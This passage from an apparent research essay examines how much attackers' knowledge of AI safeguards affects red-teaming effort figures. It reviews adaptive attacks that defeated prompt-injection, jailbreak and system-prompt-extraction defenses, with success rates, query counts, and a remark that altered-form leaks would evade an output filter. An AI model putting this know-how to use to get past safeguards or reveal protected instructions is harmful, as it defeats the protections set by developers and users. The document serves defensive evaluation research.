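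A score ranks above these and shows how close an attempt came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues explain that scores are so useful to automated attacks because a search based only on success or failure has no way to separate promising failures from hopeless ones, and becomes essentially random. When they tested filters, they gave their automated search each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Few real users would see that score unless they could run the filter themselves.

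More feedback doesn't always produce better results. Suya and colleagues built a new attack on image classifiers that used the scores of the few most likely labels. It was the best attack of its kind but did worse than existing attacks that used only the top label. The extra information can't have hurt, since an attacker can ignore it. The label-only attacks did better because researchers had spent much more effort on them. Feedback lowers the minimum work an attack requires, but a particular team may not know how to use it.

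A grader's verdict, at the top of the scale, shows whether the attacker got what he wanted, while a block notice or a score gives him information about the safeguard. This matters most when the request calls for expert knowledge. A novice who gets past every filter may not know whether the answer is correct, and may give up on a jailbreak that works or rely on one that produces nonsense. If the organisers of a test let an expert tell the testers which answers were good enough, the testers have an advantage that a real novice lacks, and the effort figure will tend to be too low for that novice. If the organisers grade everything only at the end, the figure may be too high for an attacker with the expertise to judge answers himself.

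Organisers can give attackers detailed feedback without handing over the model. Nasr and colleagues held a public contest, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to trick AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and an automatic check showed them whether they had succeeded.

### The argument about black-box audits

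How much access to give has been most controversial for audits, in which outsiders examine a system to find its risks. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also can't study the parts of the system separately. If a red team fails to get a harmful answer, it may not know whether the model refused or an output filter blocked its answer. A developer who later removed the filter would not know how much protection was left.

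Casper and colleagues add that white-box attacks are stronger and find different kinds of failure, so white-box audits are more useful even for a system that the public will only use as a black box. The evidence for this is best for image classifiers. They acknowledge that language models are harder to attack with white-box methods and that some black-box attacks on them are competitive. A year later, Nasr and colleagues still found attacks that rely on the model's internal calculations unreliable, and generally recommended attacks that work directly on the text. Reading the weights may therefore save a red team less time than the work on images suggests, although better methods could change this.

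Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Although they call it access, it is mostly knowledge. It helps auditors design better tests and judge whether a developer has fixed a flaw. The developer can provide it without giving anyone access to the weights. An effort claim about people who misuse a chatbot through ordinary accounts depends more on this knowledge than on white-box access.

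There is also a reasonable case for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, the method works whatever is inside the system, and it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The first advantage is a good reason to withhold the weights from testers when real attackers won't have them, but not to withhold the design, which an attacker with an ordinary account may know.

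Charnock and colleagues distinguish more clearly than the earlier papers between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed, which ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. They say outside evaluators still often get only black-box access, limited information and days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also warn about leaks, since an evaluator who can examine a safety classifier may learn of weaknesses that would help a real attacker. They think developers can probably manage this risk with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised document rooms.

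They then propose three levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels make agreements between developers and evaluators easier to describe. But because access and information rise together, no level covers testers who know the whole design and can only send prompts, which is the most relevant test of whether a safeguard would still work if its design leaked.

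### A grid for describing a test

The grid below lists knowledge, access and feedback separately. Scores that the model itself outputs count as access, while scores that measure how well an attempt did count as feedback. The order within each column is approximate. If a test gives several kinds of feedback, its report should list them all.

| Level | Knowledge (K) | Access (A) | Feedback (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
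| 0 | Unaware of any safeguard | No queries before the final attempt | Silence |
| 1 | Knows or suspects that a safeguard exists | Sends inputs and sees final outputs | A block notice |
| 2 | Knows what kinds of layer there are | Also sees output scores | The layer that blocked the attempt |
| 3 | Knows the full design, including the rules and training method | Can also test layers separately or switch them off | A score for each attempt |
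| 4 | Also knows the exact training data, settings and internal test results | Reads the weights and internal states | A grader's verdict |

An ordinary user of a chatbot is typically K1, A1, F1. The former employee with an ordinary account is K3, A1, F1. The attacking model that Nasr and colleagues supplied with a description of the defense was roughly K3, A2, F3. Access sometimes needs two entries. For example, a zero-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's study had the main classifier's parameters (A4) but could not query the detector (A0).

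If a test's levels are at least as high as the attacker's in every column, and the testers are at least as skilled and well funded, its effort figure should not greatly overstate the work that attacker needs. A K1, A1, F1 test doesn't support that conclusion about the former employee, and neither does a K1, A4, F3 test, in which the testers can read the weights but don't know the design. Those testers have more access than he does but less knowledge, and the grid can't show who would get through first.

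## How a hidden defense raises the measured effort

A former employee with an ordinary chatbot account has the same access and feedback as a newcomer, but already knows how the safeguards work. The simple model below uses only invented numbers to show how many hours this knowledge could save him and how the saving affects an effort claim.

### Discovery and building

As in the 200-hour example, the effort to a first success has two parts: the time spent working out the defense (D) and the time spent building an attack on it (B). An uninformed test measures D + B. In an informed test, the organisers explain the defense at the start, so the test measures only B. If D is 60 hours and B is 20, an uninformed test measures 80 hours and an informed test measures 20. The 60-hour difference comes from secrecy, since the safeguards and the testers' skill are the same in both tests.

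Professional hackers describe their work in roughly these stages. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) analysed hackers' reports from three case studies of attacks on protected software. The hackers worked out how the program functioned, formed and confirmed hypotheses about it, chose and customised tools, and then defeated the protections. The first two activities correspond to D and the others to B. The study was qualitative and left measurement to later experiments. D and B also overlap in practice, because attackers often learn something about the defense from a failed attack.

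The gap between the two reports won't equal D exactly. Informed testers need time to read the documentation, and they may choose a better attack than uninformed testers would. If reading takes three hours and the better attack saves five, the informed testers' total falls from 20 hours to 18.

### Sharing the cost of discovery

If n attackers share what one of them has discovered and each builds their own attack, the average effort is D/n + B, which is 26 hours for ten attackers and less than 21 for a hundred. When the members of a red team work separately, each spends D, so the team's average overstates the effort for attackers who share what they learn.

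In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire compares a hidden defense to a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may fall in, but later ones hear about it and walk around. By Swire's account, hiding works best when attackers are making their first attack and can't learn from their attempts or share what they learn. A public chatbot meets none of these conditions well. Swire also describes how quickly players share the secrets of a new video game online, so even a very difficult barrier stops working once one player finds a way around it.

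Some defenses reveal less than others when someone attacks them. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass repeatedly without learning it is there. A classifier that returns a block notice is like the pit, while a system that silently logs suspicious requests for later review is more like the camera. D should therefore last longer for silent monitoring than for a blocking classifier, at least until users start getting banned.

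### Leaks over time

Suppose the design, while secret, has a 5% chance of leaking each month. The chance that it is still secret after 12 months is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so the expected effort is 20 + 60 × 0.54, or about 52 hours. With a monthly leak probability of q, the expected effort after t months is B + D(1 − q)ᵗ. The table shows the expected hours for three leak rates.

| Monthly chance of a leak | At release | After 12 months | After 24 months |
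|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 73 | 67 |
| 5% | 80 | 52 | 38 |
| 20% | 80 | 24 | 20 |

An attack takes 80 hours if the design is still secret and 20 if it has leaked, so no attacker faces the 52-hour average, and using it can understate the risk. For example, if 2% of attackers will work for 80 hours, 10% for 52 and 30% for 20, an analyst who uses the average will predict that 10% get through. The correct figure is 0.54 × 2% + 0.46 × 30%, or about 15%.

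Real leak rates are hard to find. In a comment on Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. The rate probably also changes over time. Clymer and colleagues expect the pool of adversaries to grow after release, and more people probing the safeguards should make discovery more likely.

A developer can restore some of D by changing the defense. Swire suggests filling in old pits and digging new ones unpredictably, so that every attack is like a first one. But each change takes work, and the designer must check that the new arrangement is at least as secure as the old. An attacker who understood the old classifier also has a head start on its replacement, so D for the new one might be 15 hours rather than 60.

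### A leaked defense and a leaked attack

An attacker who learns the design avoids the effort of discovering it (D) but still has to develop a jailbreak (B). If someone gives the attacker a finished jailbreak, neither effort is needed and the attacker only has to follow the instructions.

Smartcard certification counts these kinds of effort separately. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, divides an attack into identification and exploitation. In identification, an attacker creates and demonstrates the attack. In exploitation, a different attacker repeats it on another card using the first attacker's script. The evaluator scores the difficulty of each phase and adds the points. An attack that takes three weeks to create scores 3 points for time, and another 3 if repeating it takes half a day.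 The guide assumes that the first attacker shares everything but acknowledges that rival criminal groups may not.

The guide also gives points for the design information an attack requires. During identification, public information scores 0, information the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement scores 2, and information only a few people know can score 9. Secrecy therefore counts towards a card's rating, but the calculation lists it separately, so a reader can see how much of the total depends on it.

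*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two AI models released six months apart. Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. Davies considers this more than 40-fold increase real progress, but calls time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes mostly measure how long it takes to repeat an attack, while the seven hours presumably include the work of finding one. The increase therefore doesn't show how much harder it had become to find an attack.

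A developer who learns of a leaked attack can patch it. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might spend. The developer adds known jailbreaks to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours. After a successful patch, an attacker who knows the design has to spend B again, but not D. So a leaked attack saves attackers more work than a leaked design, but usually for a shorter time.

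*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that, in conventional software, full disclosure of a vulnerability made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population but didn't change the total volume of attacks. Disclosing a vulnerability is closer to leaking an attack than to leaking a design, so the finding doesn't show how much protection a secret design gives.

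### When a generic attack works

An attacker doesn't need to understand a defense that a generic public attack can beat. Let G be the hours the best such attack takes. The least effort is then the smaller of G and D + B for an uninformed attacker, and the smaller of G and B for an informed one. Suppose D is 60 hours and B is 20. If G is 5, both attackers need 5 hours, and keeping the design secret adds nothing. If G is 50, the uninformed attacker needs 50 hours and the informed one needs 20, so secrecy adds 30. Secrecy adds the full 60 hours only if G is at least 80.

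Generic attacks still work on some leading models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. For an attacker who uses one of these jailbreaks, D is close to zero. Secrecy is therefore most likely to inflate effort figures for well-defended systems, whose developers have already blocked the public attacks.

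Uninformed testers may take longer than the formula predicts, because they don't know whether a generic attack will work. If they spend ten hours trying known attacks, learn nothing about the defense, and only then begin to study it, they will report 90 hours rather than 80.

### When information slows the attacker

More information can't raise the least effort possible, but it can mislead a real team and raise the hours it reports.

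Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed an experiment with 123 professional red teamers. Each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For some participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but couldn't be broken into. Participants were randomly assigned to face decoys or not, and to get or not get a notice saying "There may be deception on the network."

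Informed participants took an average of 174.6 minutes to target their first real machine, compared with 128.6 for uninformed ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so it may be chance. The networks with decoys provide stronger evidence. Informed participants targeted twice as many decoys there (an average of 3.42, compared with 1.7) and set off their first decoy alert sooner, after about 12 minutes rather than 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague notice sent people looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception".

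AI agents can react in a similar way. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid decoys, harmless code that looked vulnerable, in software projects and had agents search for vulnerabilities. An agent running Qwen3.8-Flash found 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities when there were decoys. When the prompt warned of possible decoys, the reduction was 37.2%. But the warning also made the agent find fewer vulnerabilities in code without decoys, probably because it treated real ones with suspicion. The 37.2% is relative to this lower baseline, so the percentages alone don't show whether the warning helped the agent in code with decoys.

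In both experiments, the notice said only that there might be a trap, not how the traps worked or how to recognise them. The results therefore show that a vague warning isn't enough to make a test informed, but they don't show that a full description of a safeguard would slow a red team down.

### Automated attackers

Automation may reduce D by letting an attacker test many guesses about a hidden filter with little human work. Zhang and colleagues studied 300 runs in which an agent looked for software vulnerabilities. Checking a hypothesis took about 11 times as much effort as forming one, and checking accounted for 73.8% of the agents' time. Checking a guess about a chatbot's filter may need only a few queries, so automated discovery could take less effort there, unless the developer bans the account.

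Automation can also reduce B. If it cuts D from 60 hours to 6 and B from 20 to 10, the reported effort is 16 hours for an uninformed attacker and 10 for an informed one, and secrecy accounts for 37.5% of the uninformed figure instead of 75%. If it cuts both tenfold, the figures are 8 and 2 hours, and the share stays at 75%. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents the full source code, so their results don't show which case is more likely for a hidden safeguard.

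"Hours" is also ambiguous when software does the searching. A hundred agents running for an hour use a hundred machine-hours, but perhaps only ten minutes of a person's attention. An effort claim about automated attacks needs to include separate figures for computing time and human time.

### Tests without a success

A team's failure to break the safeguards in 70 hours shows only that this team, with its budget, access and knowledge, needed more time on that occasion. If the team was uninformed, the 70 hours is a lower bound on D + B, but not on B alone. In the model, an uninformed team would fail to break the safeguards in 70 hours, while an informed team would need 20.

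Adding up the hours of many testers can greatly overstate the effort needed to break a defense. Suppose 30 uninformed testers work separately for 40 hours each. Discovering how the defense works takes 60 hours, so none of them starts building an attack. The organisers can truthfully report 1,200 hours of red teaming without a success, although an informed attacker would need 20. Inviting 300 testers on the same terms would raise the total to 12,000 hours, still without a success. If the first 30 had pooled their notes and divided the work efficiently, they could have broken the safeguards after about 80 hours in total.

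Testers differ and some may be lucky, so 30 failures provide some statistical evidence. If the testers are a random sample of a larger population, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of that population would succeed in 40 hours under the same conditions, which still allows as many as 95 successes among 1,000 such people. This bound doesn't apply to people who work for 60 hours or know the design.

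ENISA's guide says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, and must then estimate how long the easiest complete attack would take rather than use the hours spent as the final figure. If that estimate exceeds four months, the evaluator must justify the extrapolation with analysis or measurements, not intuition or a lucky success.

### An experiment to measure the gap

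A randomised experiment could measure how much secrecy adds to measured effort. The organisers would recruit comparable testers and randomly assign them, individually or in teams, to an informed or uninformed arm. Both arms would attack the same safeguards with the same access, feedback, time limit and pay. Only the informed testers would get a full description of the design, and the time they spent reading it would count towards their total. The main result would be the time to the first attack that meets a preset standard of success.

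Each tester should take part in only one arm, since nobody can forget a design after reading it. An account of the research behind the decoy experiment, published by USENIX, lists this problem among the limitations of an earlier study, in which participants took part in every condition and what they learned in one could affect the next. That study also had few participants and no control condition.

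Random assignment works better if the organisers first group testers by experience, because a small trial could otherwise put most of the experts in one arm by chance. Applicants to the red-teaming programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described themselves as anything from new to jailbreaking to full-time bug-bounty hunters. The programme invited 405 people and not all became active, so a trial should also report how many people in each arm never start or drop out.

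Some testers will run out of time before they succeed. *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022) reports 18 sessions in which skilled participants attacked software services, and counts the attempts that timed out without a success. In a trial of safeguards, analysts should treat an attempt that lasts 100 hours without success as censored, meaning that the time to success is known only to exceed 100 hours. Leaving such attempts out, or recording them as successes at 100 hours, would make the safeguards look easier to beat than they are.

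The Kaplan–Meier method handles censored attempts by counting each tester only for as long as that person was working. Suppose that, of five testers, one succeeds at 30 hours, one drops out at 40, one succeeds at 60, and two are still trying at 100. At 30 hours, four of the five have not succeeded, a share of 0.8. At 60 hours, three are still working and two of them don't succeed, so the estimated chance that the safeguards hold for 100 hours against a similar tester is 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53%. This assumes that testers don't drop out because they are making no progress. If they do, the method will understate the effort, perhaps more in the uninformed arm, where testers have more reason to get frustrated.

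There appears to be no published trial of AI safeguards that randomly assigns attackers to informed and uninformed groups and compares their time to a first success, although a more thorough search might find one. The closest match is the decoy experiment that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues analysed, which randomly assigned professionals to informed and uninformed groups. But it gave participants no fixed goal, so it couldn't measure the time to a first success.

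A trial could be fairly small if secrecy has a large effect. By a standard approximation, if the hourly chance of success differs fourfold between the two arms, a trial needs about 17 successes in total for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the difference were only 36%, about the size of the delay in the decoy experiment, the trial would need more than 300.

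## Results when attackers adapted to a known defense

Without a randomised trial of informed and uninformed attackers, the best evidence comes from researchers who learned how a defense worked and then tried to break it. They have often succeeded against defenses that looked almost perfect in their designers' own tests. But they usually also had better methods and more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from knowing the defense.

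Researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs or tunes it against the defense being tested. The usual alternative is a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks that testers reuse against every defense.

### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods worked even against an attacker who had the network's design and weights. Athalye and colleagues followed each paper's rules about what the attacker knew and how much he could alter an image. Their attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps and broke six of the defenses completely and one partly.

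All seven defenses scrambled the gradients that an attack follows but left the network's mistakes in place. One defense resized and padded each image at random. Under its designers' strongest attack, the network still classified 32.8% of images correctly, and they thought a stronger attack would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defense changed how the network encodes colours. Combined with training on altered images, it scored 80% in its designers' tests, but the new attack cut this to 30%. The training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network weaker.

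Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen newer defenses from three leading conferences. By then, nearly all papers proposing such defenses included their own adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen after studying each paper and its source code. They contacted the designers of every defense. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

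One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, made a network respond so erratically to small changes that its gradients were nearly useless. Its designers tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for their best version. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps, which seemed to find mistakes only by chance. They then ran an attack tuned to the defense, with 20,000 gradient calculations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%. The result depended both on understanding the defense well enough to choose this attack and on having a lot of computing power to run it.

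Another of the thirteen defenses flagged altered images by checking how the network's scores changed when it added random noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to zero, mainly by changing the attack's goal.

In both studies, the original testers knew everything about the defense because they had designed it. The drop in accuracy therefore came from the new testers' skill, persistence and computing power, and perhaps from their having no stake in the defense, rather than from a loss of secrecy. As with the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested, even a fully informed team can greatly overstate the effort needed to break a defense.

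These researchers also had little interest in how much effort an attack took. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is reasonable for an attacker with his own computer and a copy of the model, but a novice with an ordinary chatbot account may not try at all if an attack takes ten weeks instead of one.

### Twelve defenses for language models

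Nasr and colleagues took the same approach to twelve defenses for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Three of the defenses added instructions or markings to the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four used separate filters, and two relied on a check that the attacker was assumed not to know about.

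Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. For example, static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that handle tasks such as email and travel, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta's MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. An automated search raised this to 96%. Against Spotlighting, which marks text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted passages, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to more than 95%. PIGuard, a filter, resisted attacks better than most of the defenses, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time when the filter was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

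The search could send up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues also ran it against models with no defense, so readers can see how much work each defense added for the attacker. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
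| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

By this measure, Spotlighting forced the attacker to send one extra query and PIGuard forced 33 extra. Even 46 queries are few for a program. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

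However, the medians are too low because they leave out every scenario in which the search failed. This matters most for GPT-5 Mini, which was harder to attack. The search beat Spotlighting on that model in only 47% of scenarios, with a reported median of 73.5 queries. In the other 53%, 800 queries weren't enough, so the median over all scenarios must be above 800.

The contest with more than 500 human participants was in effect a test of uninformed attackers, because the organisers didn't tell participants that there might be defenses. Participants still beat every challenge, though not knowing about the defenses may have slowed them down. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%.

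The share of submissions that succeeded is an unreliable measure of how much a defense delayed attackers, because it depends partly on who kept submitting. The contest gave prizes for the shortest successful prompt, so people had a reason to continue after their first success. On one version of Gemini, the share fell from 11.1% without MELON to 0.4% with it. With PromptGuard, however, the share rose on five of six models, and a filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have caused that. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers the details of every defense in the system.

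### An attacker that learned from responses

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) came closer to an effort claim in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* by counting attempts until each defense failed. They put three secrets, including an access code, in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and used the results of each round to plan the next. It had only a user's access and no description of the defenses. Both the attacker and the target ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

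Each response got a leak score from 0 to 1, including 0.3 for each secret it leaked. Deep and colleagues classed scores of at least 0.9 as critical. The attack counts below are the round number multiplied by ten.

| Configuration | Attacks before a critical leak |
|---|---|
| No defense | About 90 |
| Screening of user messages | About 390 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | About 490 |
| Markers around user messages | About 840 |
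| Ranking of instructions by priority | About 2,470 |
| Rules at both ends of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| All defenses except the output filter | None in 5,000 |
| Output filter alone | None in three runs of 5,000 |
| All defenses together | None in three runs of 5,000 |

The defense with rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst leak score of 0.05 in a test of 25 rounds, or 250 attacks. Anyone who stopped there would have reported no serious leak, but the attacker succeeded about 2,500 attacks later.

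Scores stayed near zero for most of a campaign and then jumped to critical in a single round. The attacker may have spent most of its effort discovering how the defense worked and then quickly built an attack. It may also have been lucky, since a long wait followed by an abrupt break is what would happen if every attack had the same tiny chance of success. Deep and colleagues didn't run an informed attacker, whose results could have helped separate these explanations.

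Deep and colleagues conclude that the output filter, which blocks any response containing text from the system prompt, was the only defense that held. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the scoring program also checked for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter blocked almost everything that could have counted as a leak. The paper acknowledges that both the filter and the scoring program would miss a secret the model revealed in altered form. An attacker who knew how the filter worked would have had good reason to seek such leaks. The attacker in the study had no such reason, and because its score never rose above zero, it also had almost nothing to learn from.

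All the defenses combined, without the filter, did better than that conclusion suggests. They leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no leak scored above 0.1, which is too low for even one secret. The paper reports a total of 15,000 attacks for the two configurations with the filter, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its products.

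The attacker also got better feedback than a real one would. Its scores came from comparing each response with the true secrets, but a real attacker may not know whether a code the model gives is genuine. The counts may therefore be too low for an ordinary attacker and too high for one who knows the defense.

### Later tests and replies

The designers of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke do not appear to have published a reply, or at least not one that is easy to find. Other researchers have reported similar results. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses it tested, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of several defenses,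 using one small model. It concludes that a defense chosen for its good results on static attacks can fail once an attacker optimises against it. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a staged attack also got past layered safeguards that had resisted conventional attacks.

Some designers have become more careful about their claims. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defense against prompt injection and claims only that it withstands static attacks. The paper also describes trying an adaptive attack with another team's published code, but in most cases the attack's score stayed at zero throughout, so the attack had no way to improve. The paper leaves those runs out of its robustness results rather than counting them as successes for the defense, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

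The twelve defenses don't include systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios, and they add that such systems suit only a limited range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for a related group of defenses, which control an agent's actions from outside the model. In this test, the attacker knows the defender's policy. If attacks still almost never succeed, that will be much better evidence than a low attack success rate on a static set.

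### Separating knowledge from method and computing power

A large gap between static and adaptive results, such as success rates of 1% and 95%, doesn't show that the attacker gained much from knowing the defense. The adaptive attacker may know the defense, but he also gets feedback, makes many more attempts and uses a better method. These other advantages can have a large effect even when there is no defense to know about. On undefended models, the search by Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate from 30% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0% to 75% for GPT-5 Mini.

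The number of attempts alone has a large effect. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the same attacker succeeded in 13% of attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, when limited to 150 queries, and in 34% at the maximum budget. Attackers in the study also did better when they could add to a shared database of strategies during the test and reuse what they had learned in earlier cases. Tests that make every attacker start from nothing would miss this advantage.

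*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison, because Google's researchers used the same three kinds of automated attack in both the static and the adaptive tests. They tried to make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number through a calendar. For the static tests, they developed attacks on an undefended model and tried them against eight defenses. For the adaptive tests, they developed new attacks with each defense in place. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 pairs of results.

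In the other eight pairs, practising on the defended system made the attack worse. The researchers suspect that the defenses gave the search a confusing signal without making the model much safer. A real attacker could try both versions and keep the better one, so the only downside of adapting would be the extra time and query fees. A tester who tries only adaptive attacks may therefore also overstate how strong a defense is.

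Adapting made a large difference when Google tested Gemini 2.5, which it had trained to resist such attacks. A collection of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers developed attacks against Gemini 2.5 directly, the best succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario and 53.6% in an email scenario. The collection covered different tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 18%, but the researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the first test. The training did help in the email scenario, where the same kind of attack had succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0.

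One defense in the study, a plain warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, still limited one of the adaptive attacks to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% when Google combined it with the training in Gemini 2.5. However, the warning could also hinder users who want the model to share their information. The researchers say they designed the adaptive attacks to overcome particular properties of the defenses, and they also developed those attacks on the defended system. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of knowing a defense's design from the benefit of practising on the real system.

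As a small part of their work, Nasr and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. They attacked MELON, a defense that runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt in place of the user's request. If the model tries to take any of the same actions in both runs, MELON flags the text it read as containing an injected instruction. They tested the defense on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with and without telling the attacking program how MELON worked. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without that information and 95% of the time when the program had the MELON paper and the implementation details.

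The static attack had succeeded 23% of the time against MELON on this model. The uninformed search added 53 percentage points, and information about the defense added another 19, so the search mattered more in percentage points. But the search removed 69% of the static attack's failures, while the information removed 79% of the failures that were left, a larger proportion. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which contributed more, and it covers only one defense on one model. Nasr and colleagues also say that results vary a lot from one run of the search to the next.

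Even this comparison doesn't show how much effort the information saved. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 13 queries for the attack on MELON that reached 95% success on this model, but they give no median for the uninformed search. For the same reason, we can't use these studies to estimate how many hours an informed red team would have needed from the hours an uninformed team spent.

Automated attackers could fill this gap more cheaply than the two-arm experiment with people, because a program can start each run with no memory of the last. An evaluator could run the same program against the same safeguard many times, give it a description of the safeguard's design in half the runs, and record how many queries each run took. The result would apply only to attackers similar to the program, and people might gain more or less from the same information.

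## What evaluation guidelines say about attacker knowledge

Researchers who test image classifiers have a strict rule that the attacker in a test should know how the defense works. Guidelines for deployed AI systems are looser, and most call for realistic attackers or capable testers. The clearest clause on what testers should know about the safeguards is in a voluntary US draft. Some guidelines also count a safeguard as useful if it only slows attackers down, which the research checklists do not.

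### The research checklists

Athalye and colleagues broke most of the nine defenses they studied in 2018. They advised defense designers that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries, though it may keep the weights secret. This is close to K3, A1 on the grid of knowledge and access levels, where the attacker knows the design but has only an ordinary user's access.

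In their own tests, they also gave the attacker the weights, as the nine papers' claims allowed, and withheld only the random numbers that some defenses drew during the test. They left out another paper from the same conference that claimed only black-box security, presumably because a white-box attack would not have contradicted that claim.

A year later, Carlini and colleagues went further in a guide for designers and reviewers. They ask every designer to state a threat model, partly because a security claim without one is often impossible to disprove. Effort claims have the same problem. Suppose a company reports that its filters withstood 200 hours of red teaming, and an outsider then gets through in five. If the company never stated what its testers knew, it can reply that the outsider knew more about the filters, so the original claim still holds. If it had claimed that skilled testers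 with the full design documents would need at least 200 hours, the outsider's result would disprove the claim.

The guide assumes by default that the attacker has "complete knowledge of the inner workings of the defense", apart from small secrets such as a replaceable key. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect the defense's algorithm to stay secret even when the attacker has only black-box access. They also see "no justification" for studying a zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know that there is a defense at all. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They now regret not making this explicit, and discourage others from citing their study to justify such tests.

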